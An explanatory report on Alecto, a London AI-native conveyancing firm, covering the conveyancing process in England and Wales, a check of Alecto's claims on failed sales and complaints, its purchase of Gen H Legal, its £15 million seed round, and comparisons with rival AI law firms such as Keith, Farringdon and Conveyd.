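# Alecto, an AI-native conveyancing firm, and its £15 million seed round

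## How conveyancing works in England and Wales

Alecto is a London law firm that handles the legal side of buying and selling homes, using human conveyancers and AI agents (software built on a language model that carries out a task over several steps). On 17 November 2026, it announced a £15 million seed round, an early sale of shares to investors, and said it aims to become the UK's leading provider of property legal services in 2027 (Rose, 2026, *AI-native conveyancing firm raises £15m in seed funding*). The venture capital and private equity firm Insight Partners led the round, which *London-Based AI Legal Startup Alecto Raises $20M* (Perez, 2026) reports as $20 million.

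Conveyancing is the legal work of transferring ownership of land or a home. The UK has around 1.2 million residential sales a year, according to *Home buying and selling reform* (2025), a consultation paper from the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG). Most take place in England and Wales, where the buyer and the seller normally each hire a conveyancer, meaning any lawyer who does this work. The estate agent finds the buyer and negotiates the price. The conveyancers then have to establish that the seller owns the property, find out what obligations come with it, and make sure that the money and the ownership change hands at the same time.

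### From accepted offer to exchange

For example, a seller who is buying another home accepts an offer through the estate agent from a buyer who needs a mortgage. Neither side is legally bound yet, and in most cases no legal work has begun. Legal Choices, a public information website about legal services, describes the offer as the normal time to instruct, or hire, a conveyancer. Sellers could start earlier. In a survey by the property data company Landmark, covered in Legal Futures' *Property transactions spike at 123 days driving industry to seek greater certainty*, 89% of sellers said they would instruct a conveyancer before listing if that made the sale faster.

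Each firm first checks its client's identity. The buyer's firm also asks where the money comes from, so the buyer must provide bank statements and perhaps a letter from a parent who is giving part of the deposit. Anti-money-laundering law requires these checks, and MHCLG complains that estate agents, lenders and conveyancers all repeat them within a single transaction. The conveyancer has to wait for the client to send the documents, which the client may first need to get from a bank.

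Meanwhile the seller's conveyancer puts together the contract pack, and the buyer's conveyancer can do little until it arrives. The pack includes the title register and title plan from HM Land Registry, the government body that records who owns land in England and Wales. The register names the owner and lists mortgages, rights of way and restrictions on use, and the plan shows the general position of the boundaries. These documents cause little delay, as 91.8% of such information requests took a day or less according to HM Land Registry's *processing times* for August 2026. The seller's own paperwork, chiefly a long questionnaire about the property, takes longer. For a leasehold flat, the pack also needs information from the freeholder or managing agent, who, according to MHCLG, often has little incentive to hurry and can charge high fees.

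Once it does, the buyer's conveyancer reads the title, drafts any changes to the contract and orders searches. These are enquiries to the local authority about planning and roads, the water company about drains, and data providers about flooding, contamination or old mine workings. The buyer's side then has to wait for their replies. Landmark told the ministry that ordering searches at the start cut the average transaction by four weeks. Landmark sells this service, so its figure should be treated with some caution, but it is plausible that ordering searches early saves time.

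The searches and the title usually raise questions, such as whether the council signed off the loft conversion or who pays for the shared drive. The buyer's conveyancer sends these as written enquiries to the seller's conveyancer, who passes them to the seller. The seller may have to ask someone else, and the answers come back by the same route. If an answer is unsatisfactory, the buyer's conveyancer sends a further enquiry. Legal Choices says slow replies to questions are the most common cause of delay.

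Meanwhile, the lender values the home and issues a mortgage offer. It usually appoints the buyer's conveyancer to act for it too, provided that the firm is on its lender panel, the list of law firms approved to do this. The conveyancer explains the title, the searches and the replies to the buyer, and tells the lender about anything that could affect its security, such as a short lease or a missing consent. It eventually certifies to the lender that the title is sound. If the lender has to decide whether to accept a defect, everyone else has to wait for its decision.

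When the buyer and seller are both content, they sign identical copies of the contract and the buyer pays a deposit, typically 10% of the price. The conveyancers agree a completion date and then exchange contracts, usually by telephone, which makes the contract binding. A seller who then refuses to complete has to return the deposit and pay compensation. Mondaq's *I Am Buying A Property*, a guide by practising property solicitors, calls this "very expensive" and very unusual.

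### Withdrawal and chains

Before exchange, either side can usually walk away without owing the other anything. The law in England and Wales enforces an agreement to sell land only if it is in writing and signed, and an accepted offer is neither. Buyers make offers knowing very little about the legal state of the property, and MHCLG argues that it would be unreasonable to bind them before they have that information. But this also means that people spend money on a sale that may never happen. The ministry estimates that a failed transaction costs the seller around £800 on average.

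Chains make the problem worse. Suppose a first-time buyer is buying a flat from a couple, who are buying a house from a family, who are buying another house. People who are both buying and selling don't want to be bound to one without the other, so everyone in the chain normally exchanges contracts on the same day, once the slowest file is ready. If one party withdraws, every sale in the chain can stop. A fast conveyancer in the middle of a chain can finish its own work early and still not complete any sooner, because the other firms are not ready.

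### Completion and registration

Completion, when the buyer pays and the home changes hands, often comes a week or two after exchange. Between the two, the buyer's conveyancer searches the register one last time, which also protects the buyer against competing applications for a limited period. The conveyancer then asks the lender for the mortgage money, which according to Mondaq usually arrives the day before completion.

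On completion day, the buyer's conveyancer sends the balance to the seller's conveyancer. Once the money arrives, the seller's conveyancer phones the estate agent to release the keys and pays off the seller's mortgage. In a short chain this can be over by mid-morning. A longer chain takes more time, because each firm needs the proceeds of its client's sale before it can pay for that client's purchase.

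The buyer's conveyancer still has two jobs to do at this point, though the clients tend to regard the matter (a lawyer's word for one client's case) as finished. The first is to file a tax return and pay the tax, which is stamp duty land tax in England, due within 14 days, or land transaction tax in Wales, due within 30. The second is to apply to HM Land Registry to record the new owner and the new mortgage.

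That application can take a long time. HM Land Registry completes 35.9% of changes to existing titles within a day, mostly simple ones that its systems process automatically, but 33.8% take more than three months. New leases and first registrations are slower, and half of first registrations take longer than about eight months. If an application contains an error or omission, the registry sends a requisition, a request to correct or complete it. Between 55% and 65% of the more complex applications need this kind of clarification. The wait rarely threatens the buyer's ownership, because legal protection runs from the day the registry receives a valid application, but it can inconvenience an owner who wants to sell or remortgage.

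### The two professions

Solicitors and licensed conveyancers can both handle the whole conveyancing process. A licensed conveyancer specialises in property transfers, while a solicitor may also practise other law, which helps if the purchase leads to a boundary dispute or involves a divorce. CILEX Conveyancing Practitioners, a smaller group, also specialise in property. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates solicitors and most law firms. The Council for Licensed Conveyancers (CLC), the specialist regulator of conveyancing firms, regulates Alecto.

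Clients seldom notice which kind of lawyer they have, but the difference matters to a firm that wants to handle many transactions, because CLC rules let it act for both buyer and seller, with written consent and a different authorised person for each. Standard SRA rules do not allow this, according to LawFuel's *AI-Native Law Firm Keith Secures £2M to Automate 80% of Conveyancing Work*, an article about a would-be rival to Alecto.

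England and Wales had 10,724 solicitors working in residential conveyancing in January 2026, more than 2,000 fewer than at the end of 2021, according to Solicitors Journal's *Falling conveyancer numbers raise concern*.

Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own property law and land registries. In Scotland, sellers provide a Home Report before listing a property, and buyers and sellers commit to the sale earlier than in England and Wales. Many "UK" or "British" averages combine the Scottish system with the slower one in England and Wales.

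### How long it takes and what it costs

Published transaction times differ by more than a month, mainly because they are counted from different starting points. Landmark measures a purchase from the conveyancer's instruction to completion. Legal Futures reported Landmark's average as 75 days in 2007, 104 in 2019, 120 in 2024 and 123 in 2025. MHCLG used the 120-day figure but described it as the time from the accepted offer. Since most buyers instruct a conveyancer after their offer is accepted, the time from offer to completion must be somewhat longer.

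The property portal Rightmove counts from the agreed sale, and its average for Britain is higher, at 154 days in July 2026, with 174 in London and 98 in Scotland, according to Eastern Eye's *Why buying a home in London now takes nearly six months*. Which? quotes Rightmove's chief executive giving a longer UK average of 170 days. The data firm TwentyCi's figure of about 123 days is identical to Landmark's, but it stops at exchange, so the match is a coincidence. The 12 weeks that Legal Choices still gives as normal looks optimistic. About four months from instruction, or five from the agreed sale, is a fair summary for now. A conveyancing firm that advertises a faster average needs to say when its count starts and ends.

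Legal bills consist of the firm's own fee and disbursements, which are sums it passes on to others for searches, registration and so on. MHCLG puts average conveyancing costs at £1,540 for a buyer and £930 for a seller. Figures from the comparison site reallymoving are similar. HomeOwners Alliance's *The costs of buying a house in 2026* uses them to put the cost of a purchase at £1,509, including disbursements and VAT. Today's Conveyancer's *Conveyancing costs fail to keep pace with inflation* reports £2,438 for a sale and purchase together in the second quarter of 2026.

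It is less clear whether conveyancing prices are rising. Reallymoving's average, drawn from more than 82,000 quotes, rose by 0.1% in a year. A study by the home-buying company Property Solvers, which Property Industry Eye covered, puts the 2026 price at £1,390 for freehold purchases and £1,743 for leasehold purchases, both up by about 10%. The study assumes a £300,000 home, whereas reallymoving averages quotes for whatever its users ask about. Reallymoving's figure seems the better guide to what people are offered because it comes from a larger sample of actual quotes. The firm keeps less than the client pays because it passes the disbursements on to third parties.

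### Does one sale in three fall through?

In a job advert for conveyancers, Alecto describes the existing service as "slow, opaque, and failing". As evidence, it says that one in three property transactions falls through and that complaints run 3.3 times higher than in any other legal sector, but it gives no source for either figure.

The first is also the government's figure. MHCLG says that around one in three transactions fail, costing buyers and sellers about £400 million a year, and it repeated the proportion in its *Home buying and selling reform roadmap* (2026). The footnote in the consultation paper cites research that the consultancy TPX Impact did for the ministry in 2023. The ministry lists this research as unpublished, so outsiders can't see what TPX Impact counted as a transaction or as a failure.

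Public data give a lower figure. *Fall-through rates decline but London completions wobble* (Murray-West, 2026) reports that TwentyCi's fall-through rate was 23.7% in the first quarter of 2026, or 67,489 sales, down from 24% a year earlier. TwentyCi defines the rate as the share of concluded listings with an agreed sale that failed to complete. Even in Inner London, the outlier, the rate was 27%.

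Rightmove counts failed sales differently. LBC's *£900m economic opportunity in England ‘lost to property sales falling through’* reports Rightmove data in which 23% of transactions fell through at first but completed later, and another 6% fell through without the home returning to the market within a year. If those groups do not overlap, 29 homes in every 100 had a failed sale. But the 23 that eventually sold needed at least two agreed sales each. Counting two for each gives 123 agreed sales per 100 homes, of which 29, or 23.6%, failed, almost exactly TwentyCi's rate. The match may be partly luck, since the periods differ and some homes lose more than one buyer, but it suggests how "nearly a quarter" and "nearly a third" can describe the same market.

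Alecto's claim has official backing but is on the high side. About one agreed sale in four fails, and perhaps three sellers in ten experience a failed sale. The claim is even weaker as evidence against conveyancers. Sales can fail because buyers change their minds, lenders refuse loans or surveyors find damp, and none of these sources includes an estimate of how many failures a better lawyer would have prevented. In Scotland only 9% of transactions fall through. MHCLG attributes part of that lower rate to earlier binding agreements, which a firm in England cannot introduce by working faster.

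### Are complaints 3.3 times higher?

The Legal Ombudsman deals with complaints that lawyers have failed to resolve with their own clients. In the year to March 2026 it accepted 3,039 complaints about residential conveyancing, 2.6 times as many as the 1,147 about wills and probate, the next largest category. A year earlier the figures were 2,153 and 1,128, a ratio of 1.9, and the percentage changes reported with those figures imply a ratio of about 2.4 for 2023/24. In 2021/22 the Ombudsman took on 1,803 conveyancing cases for investigation and 750 about personal injury, also a ratio of 2.4.

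Conveyancing drew more complaints than any other area of law in each of those four years, but the ratio to the next-largest category was never 3.3. The ratio can exceed 3.3 against a smaller category. Legal Futures' *Big spike in conveyancing complaints to Legal Ombudsman* lists 825 complaints about family law in 2025/26, which gives a ratio of 3.7, but Alecto's comparison is with "any other legal sector". Alecto may have used a different year or dataset, but these figures don't support its number.

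A bigger difficulty is that these figures are counts, not rates. Far more people move house than sue for an injury, and the Legal Ombudsman accepts that the volume of transactions partly explains the volume of complaints. More than a million sales completed in England and Wales in 2024/25, so 3,039 complaints is roughly 0.3% of a year's sales, and about half that per client, since each sale has a buyer and a seller. (The Law Society Gazette gave 0.17% next to a figure of 647 complaints, but 647 covers a single quarter and works out at 0.06%.) The ombudsman's reports do not give the number of probate matters, so they do not show whether conveyancing clients are more likely to complain than probate clients.

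The Legal Ombudsman found poor service in 78% of the conveyancing complaints it assessed in 2025/26, compared with 79% for wills and probate and 72% overall. The number of conveyancing complaints it accepted rose by 41% in a year, mostly because of delay, poor communication and problems with registration after completion. The ombudsman's *Spotlight on: Residential Conveyancing* says these complaints are more often about communication, unrealistic expectations and badly explained delays than about the quality of the legal work.

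## Alecto and its seed round

### Gen H and its law firm

Will Rice, who founded and runs Alecto, came to conveyancing from mortgage lending. In 2019 he co-founded Gen H, a technology-focused lender aimed mainly at people struggling to buy a first home. In a job advert, Alecto credits him with growing Gen H to £1 billion of lending a year. Gen H's legal name, which is used in company records, is Imagine Mortgages Limited, according to a product document from Gen H (2026).

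A lender can approve a mortgage quickly and still wait months for the lawyers to finish. Gen H wanted to offer the mortgage and the legal work together, so it opened a law firm. The firm's company, Generation Home Legal Limited, dates from March 2021. The CLC licensed the firm, which traded as Gen H Legal, in October 2022. In April 2023, Gen H opened the service, at first only for purchases, to all its direct customers and to the clients of more than 11,000 mortgage brokers (Gen H, 2023). Gen H said the lender and the law firm worked "at arm's length" to protect the customer. On its help pages, Gen H also offered the service to people borrowing from other lenders.

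Much of Alecto's pitch dates from 2023, when Gen H Legal promised a dedicated conveyancer, updates without jargon and good service at prices most people could afford. Gen H didn't mention AI in its announcement.

The law firm stayed small. Endole's *Generation Home Legal Limited*, a profile built from public company records, puts it in the smallest size band, with fewer than ten employees and turnover under £1 million. At the end of 2023 the firm had £478,500 in the bank, but its debts exceeded its assets by about £82,000.

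In May 2025, Jones (2025) reported in *Gen H appoints new CEO to succeed founder Will Rice* that Rice was handing over to his deputy, Graham McClelland, after six years. Rice stayed on Gen H's board as a non-executive director and founded Alecto that September.

### Buying a licensed firm

Alecto needed a licence to do conveyancing, and Rice got one by buying his old firm. Rose reports, citing Companies House records, that Rice paid Gen H £326,558 for Generation Home Legal and renamed it Alecto Conveyancing. Rose's wording suggests this happened in 2025, but Endole's *Alecto Conveyancing Limited* dates the change of control to 19 January 2026, and the company filed its new name a day later. The two sides may have agreed the deal earlier.

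Rice was on both sides of the sale, since he sat on Gen H's board and was already a director of the firm it was selling. This is common enough when a founder takes a business out of a former company, but it means the price may not be what a stranger would have paid. The price of £326,558 was also well above the firm's book value, judging by the 2023 accounts, so most of it was probably for things that don't appear on a balance sheet.

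The most obvious of these is the licence. Keith, a start-up planning a similar AI conveyancing service, had to seek CLC authorisation before it could open, according to LawFuel. Gen H Legal took about 18 months from incorporation to get its licence. Alecto skipped that stage. According to Jack & Jill's *Senior Product Engineer at Alecto*, a recruitment advert online by 8 April 2026, Alecto had launched two months earlier. It therefore probably started trading around the beginning of February, a few weeks after the purchase.

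The firm also came with people who knew how to run it. The two licensed conveyancers among its directors appear to have stayed, although McClelland and the solicitor who had led Gen H Legal left the board on the day of the sale.

Places on lender panels may have been just as useful, because a new firm has to persuade each lender to accept it without a track record. Gen H Legal served other lenders' borrowers, so it must have had some panel places already. Alecto now says it is on 65 panels, but it hasn't said how many it inherited. The drawback of buying an existing company is that it comes with its history, including liability for any mistakes in old matters.

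Alecto therefore consists of at least two companies. Alecto Legal Limited, which Rose describes as Rice's company, owns Alecto Conveyancing, the regulated law firm. Outside investors presumably hold their shares in Alecto Legal, since Insight's representative joined its board.

Alecto Legal also applied to register the name "Alecto" as a trade mark in July 2026. The entry in the Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/030* (2026) covers conveyancing, wills, and AI software sold as a service. Companies tend to draft these applications broadly, so the inclusion of software is weak evidence that Alecto plans to sell it. The mention of wills fits its stated plan to move into other consumer law.

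### Did Alecto start as a matching service?

The recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle has two profiles of Alecto that describe it differently. One calls it an "AI-powered matchmaking service" that puts consumers in touch with estate agents, financial advisers and property lawyers. The other, *Alecto*, describes it as a regulated law firm with in-house lawyers. Alecto may have begun by referring clients to other firms and later hired lawyers itself.

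The dates don't fit that story very well. The matchmaking profile was still online in July 2026, a month after the in-house one appeared, and in August Welcome to the Jungle carried a third version that mixed the two. The matchmaking text looks like the oldest because it lists no more than 20 employees, while the in-house profile lists between 21 and 100. But nobody outside the site can tell when its staff wrote the matchmaking text.

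Other evidence points to an in-house service from the start of trading. Alecto owned a licensed conveyancing firm from January, and by the end of that month one of its investors, Firstminute Capital, was describing it as an "AI native consumer lawfirm". Alecto also sought staff for whom a referral service would have little use. In March it posted a job advert, *Head of Conveyancing*, for a manager to build a team of conveyancers, share out their cases and work with the head of legal practice on compliance. By April it was recruiting conveyancers to run purchases and sales themselves.

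The job site also wrote the profiles itself. Even the in-house version describes Alecto as "matching" clients with its own lawyers, as if someone had edited the old text. The writer may have misunderstood the business or worked from an early plan. Rice could have considered a matching service in late 2025, before he had a licensed firm, but there is no good evidence that Alecto ever ran one.

### How a seed round works

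A young company that spends more than it earns has to cover the gap, and banks are reluctant to lend to a business with little history. In a seed round, the company creates new shares and sells them to investors. It doesn't have to repay the money it raises.

The share price depends on the pre-money valuation, which is what the two sides agree the company is worth before the new money arrives. Adding the new money gives the post-money valuation. The investors' stake is their investment divided by the post-money valuation. For example, if a company is worth £60 million and raises £15 million, it is worth £75 million afterwards and the investors own 15/75, or 20%. Existing shareholders keep their shares but own a smaller part of the company, so a founder who had 70% would now have 56%.

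One investor usually leads a seed round. The lead negotiates the terms, tends to put in the most money and often takes a board seat. Other funds then join on similar terms, sometimes with angel investors, who are individuals investing their own money.

If the company does well, it normally sells more shares in larger rounds called Series A, Series B and so on. Lawhive, another British law firm built around AI, raised $40 million in a Series A and then $60 million in a Series B less than a year later, according to Fortune (2026). The names of the rounds have no legal definition, so a "seed" company may be two founders with an idea or, like Alecto, a firm with 85 staff and paying clients.

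### The November round

Alecto announced its round on 16 November 2026. *AI law firm Alecto raises $20m as it targets UK conveyancing* (Young, 2026) and *Alecto raises $20M seed funding to make UK property law more accessible* (Dotson, 2026) reported it that day. Rose's article, dated 18 November, says Alecto announced it "yesterday", which is a day too late.

Insight Partners led the round. The other funds and companies that invested were Firstminute Capital, Blue Lion Global, Andrena Ventures, FJ Labs, Antiportfolio Ventures, the Rigby Group and the London law firm Mishcon de Reya. The angel investors included John Reynolds, founder of the keyboard app SwiftKey, and Simon Rogerson, chief executive of Octopus Group. Welcome to the Jungle names Octopus Group as a backer, but Young lists Rogerson as an angel, so he seems to have invested his own money.

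Alessandro Luciano, a principal at Insight, has become a director of Alecto Legal. He can vote on the board's decisions and see the accounts in detail, but as a director he has to act in the company's interests and not just Insight's.

Alecto says the money will pay for expansion into other areas of consumer law and into new countries. It plans its first launch abroad in 2027, the same year it aims to lead the UK market. It has not published a budget or named the first country.

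### Old backers and new ones

Rose lists Mishcon de Reya, Rogerson and Firstminute among the "new investors", but they were not new to Alecto. Firstminute's website already listed the company in January, and Alecto's advert *Conveyancer (Residential)*, online by 20 April, named all three as backers.

Young reports that all three also took part in the November round, so the simplest explanation is that they invested early and then invested again. That would be normal for Firstminute. F4 Fund's profile *Firstminute Capital* says the firm tries to be the first fund to back a company and often joins later rounds led by others. Firstminute already knew Rice because it had invested in Gen H, and Firstminute co-founder Spencer Crawley sits on Gen H's board. Mishcon de Reya has backed at least one other legal start-up, Ctrl AI, at an even earlier stage.

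The £15 million may include some of the earlier money. Start-ups sometimes take cash from their first backers, issue the shares later and announce everything as one round. Alecto has not said how much each investor paid or when, so it could have received less than £15 million in November.

Insight appears to be a new investor. Alecto's job adverts from April and June named Firstminute but not Insight, and a company hiring in a competitive market would probably have mentioned such a large backer.

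### What the shares cost and what investors want

Alecto has not announced its valuation or the size of the stake it sold, and none of the coverage gives either figure. Companies House filings may show more, since a UK company has to report new shares and what investors paid for them.

For now, any figure for Alecto's valuation is a rough guess. Firstminute Capital's *About* gives its usual investment as £1 million to £3 million, and F4 Fund says Firstminute typically aims for about 10% of a company. Those terms imply a value of £10 million to £30 million. If Alecto had still been worth £30 million before the November round, selling £15 million of new shares would have given the new investors a third of the company. That is a lot for a seed round, so the valuation was probably higher. A more typical 20% stake would mean a valuation of £75 million after the investment.

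Seed investors make money if they can later sell their shares for much more than they paid, either when another company buys the business or when it lists on a stock exchange. They don't expect interest or, usually, dividends. Many start-ups fail and return little or nothing, so the successes have to cover the losses. An investor may therefore hope for ten times its money from any one company, even though most will return far less.

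Suppose Alecto's seed investors did buy 20% for £15 million, and Alecto then sells another 20% in each of two later rounds. If the seed investors don't buy again, their stake falls to 12.8%. For that stake to be worth £150 million, ten times what they paid, Alecto would have to be worth about £1.2 billion. Alecto puts the UK conveyancing market at $3.3 billion, or roughly £2.5 billion, and thousands of conveyancers share it.

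This helps explain why a firm that has been trading for less than a year is already talking about other countries. Young reports that Alecto estimates the market for all UK consumer legal services at $23 billion and the world market at several hundred billion dollars. (Dotson puts UK consumer legal services at more than £55 billion, but that figure seems to cover the whole UK legal market, since 51% of it is business and commercial work.) A modest, profitable conveyancing firm could be a good business for its owners but a disappointing investment for a venture capital fund.

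### Why £15 million is a large seed round

Alecto's seed round was seven and a half times as large as Keith's, which raised £2 million according to Legal Futures' *Meet Keith*. It also looks large compared with seed rounds outside the law. F4 Fund lists three others that Firstminute joined in the summer of 2026, worth €6.6 million, $11 million and $16 million, all smaller than Alecto's $20 million. Alecto's round was half the size of Lawhive's Series A.

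The comparison with Keith is a little unfair, because Keith raised its money before it had opened, while Alecto had been serving clients for months and could show investors £6 million of annualised revenue. Alecto had also raised money from some of the same people before, and many start-ups in that position would call their next round a Series A. Rice's record probably helped too. Welcome to the Jungle says Gen H raised more than £50 million from venture capital funds under him.

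Alecto also has a large wage bill for such a young company. It offers conveyancers between £30,000 and £100,000 a year, plus a bonus of up to half their salary, and has advertised an engineering job at £125,000 to £150,000. If its 85 employees cost an average of £75,000 each, the wage bill is about £6.4 million a year. At that rate, £15 million would cover a little over two years of wages, before any income from clients. It would run out sooner if Alecto hired for a launch abroad.

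## What an AI-native law firm is

Alecto calls itself an AI-native law firm, a term with no legal definition. It usually means a regulated firm that designs its work around AI from the start and sells the finished legal service rather than software. Traditional firms add AI to an older way of working, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Native Firms, Built by Private Equity, Will Strain Legacy Model* (2026).

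People use the term loosely. Wooff (2026), in *A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm*, counts four kinds of AI-native firm. They range from Garfield, where customers can pursue a debt without speaking to a lawyer, to Pierson Ferdinand, a commercial partnership that opened with 130 lawyers and uses AI in place of junior ones. Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026) uses the term in its headline for Conclusive Legal, and also describes the firm as "human first". The firm's clients begin with a call to a solicitor, and a solicitor signs off every document after the AI has checked it, according to Entrepreneur UK's *The £12bn SME justice gap*. By that standard, many ordinary firms will soon count as AI-native.

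### Three tests

Under a stricter definition, an AI-native law firm is a regulated firm that sells legal outcomes, such as a completed house purchase. It must also have designed its work around AI from the start, and AI must do a substantial share of that work.

Outsiders can check the first part easily. Regulators publish registers of the firms they license, and a firm's website usually shows whether it sells conveyancing or software subscriptions.

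It is harder to check whether a firm designed its work around AI. The founding date is only a partial guide, because a new firm can copy old methods and an old company can start again. Alecto does its conveyancing through Gen H's old law firm, so it would fail a test based on that company's age. How a firm organises its work is a better test, and Alecto has a good case for passing it. It had only three staff in January 2026, so it had few established habits to change, and it has built its own software.

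Nobody outside a firm can check how much of the work AI does. Some firms publish percentages, but they don't say what they are counting. Keith expects to automate about 80% of the process. The founders of Conveyd, another conveyancing start-up, put their share at around half. Suppose a purchase takes 100 steps, of which 80 are two-minute reminders and 20 are half-hour legal tasks. A firm that automates only the reminders automates 80% of the steps but saves about 21% of the time.

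Ed Boulle, who founded the conveyancing firm Farringdon, declined to give a percentage, calling the question a "hard one to judge" in Today's Conveyancer's *Legal-technology founder launches AI powered conveyancing firm*. Alecto hasn't given a figure either.

### Orbital and Farringdon

Boulle also co-founded Orbital, a London company that sells AI software to property lawyers. The software summarises title documents, leases and searches. It runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which about 20 property lawyers help to adapt, according to Commercial Observer's *Real Estate Law Platform Orbital Raises $60M Series B* (2026). Orbital may use AI as heavily as any firm in this section, but it fails the first test because it doesn't act for buyers or sellers.

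Boulle says Orbital supports almost 10% of residential transactions in England and Wales. That would be roughly 100,000 a year, or half of the 200,000 transactions it supports worldwide. Commercial Observer describes Orbital as a mostly commercial business that has begun some residential work, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. "Supports" could mean as little as summarising one document. Even so, a good number of conveyancers at traditional firms must already be using Orbital's AI.

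Farringdon is a law firm regulated by the CLC. It planned to start in May 2026 with six lawyers. Some would run clients' cases, while others, called conveyancing engineers, would build and test the AI workflows. A head of legal practice would oversee compliance and handle difficult cases.

*Farringdon launches an AI conveyancing agency to beat homemoving stress* (Murray-West, 2026) lists several kinds of AI agent at the firm. Some analyse property data to anticipate the buyer's enquiries, some help sellers with their forms, and others check files for risks as the case proceeds. But Boulle told Today's Conveyancer that Farringdon had only "started experimenting" with the agent that checks files, so part of this list was still a plan.

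An executive at the estate agency JLL, one of Farringdon's first partners, welcomed the launch. JLL's venture capital arm is an investor in Orbital, so the endorsement is not independent.

Farringdon passes the first test and appears to pass the second. It hasn't published enough to settle the third.

### Keith and Conveyd

Keith has the most ambitious design of the conveyancing firms, with 38 specialised agents that handle different parts of a transaction, often at the same time. They review title documents and search results, process letters and draft replies. Co-founder Andy Shovel said in Artificial Lawyer's *AI-First ‘Keith’ Bags £2m For Property Work* that a qualified conveyancer would approve everything before it went to the client or the other side.

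That can't be literally true, because Shovel also told Legal Futures that clients would be able to phone or message an agent at any hour and get an immediate answer. A conveyancer can't approve each sentence of a phone call in advance, so the rule presumably covers only documents and formal letters. Humans would also transfer the money, at least at first.

Keith planned to open at the end of summer 2026, once it had a CLC licence, but it is unclear whether it did. Bruce Griffin, who runs the established firm Eden Conveyancing, mentioned the "launch" of Keith and Farringdon on 2 December in Legal Futures' *AI-native conveyancing* (2026). He may have meant that Keith had opened, or only that it had announced itself and raised money. There is no firm public evidence that Keith has a licence or any clients.

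Conveyd has a longer record. It launched in March 2025 and had handled hundreds of transactions by the time it raised its seed round, according to *AI conveyancing platform Conveyd raises £2.5m in seed funding* in Today's Conveyancer. Its software checks identities, orders searches, writes reports on searches and mortgages, and chases overdue replies. Lawyers give advice, register titles and handle the money.

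Today's Conveyancer described Conveyd as a platform that combines AI with specialist lawyers, but by November 2026 Loc (2026) was calling it a law firm in *AI conveyancing firm launches pre-offer property tool*. This matters for the first test because a platform can introduce clients to lawyers at another firm without being regulated as a law firm. If Conveyd holds its own licence, it has a good claim to be AI-native. Its new tool, Property Preview, gives buyers legal information about a home before they make an offer.

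The day after Alecto announced its round, *AI-driven conveyancing start-up set to expand nationally* (Rose, 2026) reported on another rival, which had opened in Sheffield and was selling its service through estate agents.

### Lawhive, Muve and Garfield

Lawhive started with AI software and then bought a traditional firm, Woodstock Legal Services, in 2025. According to the Law Gazette, Lawhive called the purchase the first of its kind and said the combined business would target conveyancing. *Legal AI platform Lawhive acquires UK law firm*, in Today's Conveyancer, reports Lawhive's complaint that property lawyers spend hours filling in forms and chasing documents.

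Lawhive now sells legal services through a regulated firm, so it passes the first test. It is doubtful that Woodstock, the firm it bought, passes the second, because Woodstock's lawyers already had their own ways of working. Alecto also bought an existing firm, but it was tiny and would have been much easier to rebuild.

Muve, an older firm, fails the second test because it designed its service before modern AI existed. Its parent company, Connect2Law, dates from 2016 and has served tens of thousands of customers. Osborne Clarke (2026), the law firm that advised one of its investors, calls it "tech-enabled". According to Tech.eu, Muve was already offering customers an online portal and using AI to process documents when it raised an earlier £1.1 million. Despite failing the test, Muve could use as much AI today as some firms that pass.

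Garfield is the clearest example of an AI-native firm, though it doesn't do conveyancing. It helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. A customer uploads an invoice or contract, and the software checks whether the claim is valid and drafts the letters and court documents for a flat fee. Goodman reports in *The way that AI-native law firms handle legal tasks and processes* that co-founder Philip Young, a former litigator, checks every document before the firm submits it.

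Alecto would find it hard to automate as much as Garfield does. A small claim follows a set procedure and concerns a modest sum. A house purchase involves a lender, another law firm and often a chain of other sales, and a mistake can cost far more.

The table lists each company's regulator, funding and latest known position. A dash means the source in the last column doesn't give that information.

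| Company | Regulator | Funding | Latest known position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alecto | CLC | £15m seed round | Trading, November 2026 | Rose |
| Orbital | Not a law firm | $60m Series B | Selling software in the UK and US, January 2026 | Commercial Observer |
| Farringdon | CLC | — | Due to take clients from May 2026 | Murray-West |
| Keith | CLC licence sought | £2m seed round | Opening not confirmed | Legal Futures |
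| Conveyd | — | £2.5m seed round | Launched a new tool, November 2026 | Today’s Conveyancer; Loc |
| Lawhive | Owns a regulated firm | $40m Series A and $60m Series B | Moving into conveyancing | Fortune; Law Gazette |
| Muve | — | £1.1m early round; new investor in 2026 | Trading, March 2026 | Tech.eu; Osborne Clarke |
| Garfield | SRA | — | Trading, July 2026 | Wooff |

Alecto has announced by far the largest round among the companies that focus on conveyancing for the public, although the size of Muve's latest investment is unknown.

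### How Alecto works

Rose reports that Alecto promises clients its technology "reads, checks and chases every part of your move around the clock", while their own conveyancer makes "every decision that matters". Alecto hasn't published a detailed account of how this works. In an ordinary purchase, the technology would presumably read the title register, the search results and the seller's forms, check them for gaps and contradictions, and chase the managing agent or the other law firm for late replies.

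The promise about decisions is vague because it depends on which decisions matter. Approving a mortgage report plainly does. It is less clear whether smaller judgments do, such as deciding that a reply to an enquiry is good enough or that a search result needs no follow-up. A case contains many of these, and Alecto hasn't said which ones its software can make alone.

According to its job adverts, Alecto has its own case management system, the software that holds each client's documents and tracks what has to happen next. The head of conveyancing's job includes working with the technology team on this system and on the "caseload allocation logic", the rules for sharing out cases. Because Alecto owns the system, it can change it whenever its conveyancers find a better way to work, without waiting for a supplier as a firm that rents its software must.

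Alecto has advertised for engineers who have built AI agents that go "beyond simple prompting". The advert also lists the firm's software tools, including one for "event-driven workflows", in which one event automatically starts the next task. For example, when a drainage search arrives, an agent could read it without waiting for a conveyancer to open the file. The advert doesn't say that Alecto uses the tool this way, but doing so would fit the promise to work around the clock.

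Most of the listed tools are ordinary ones for building websites and apps, and the advert doesn't name an AI model. The choice may not matter much. Keith began mostly with OpenAI's models and moved to Anthropic's within months because they worked better. Competitors can buy the same models, so any lasting technical advantage would have to come from what Alecto builds around them, such as its instructions, checks and records of past cases.

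The conveyancers work mostly from home and manage what Alecto calls "high-volume caseloads". AI tools handle routine tasks, which is supposed to free the conveyancers for difficult legal points and for clients. The advert doesn't specify how many cases each conveyancer handles.

Alecto measures each conveyancer on the quality of their legal work, customer satisfaction, speed and number of cases. It reviews their performance every month and uses these measures to set their bonus, which it pays twice a year.

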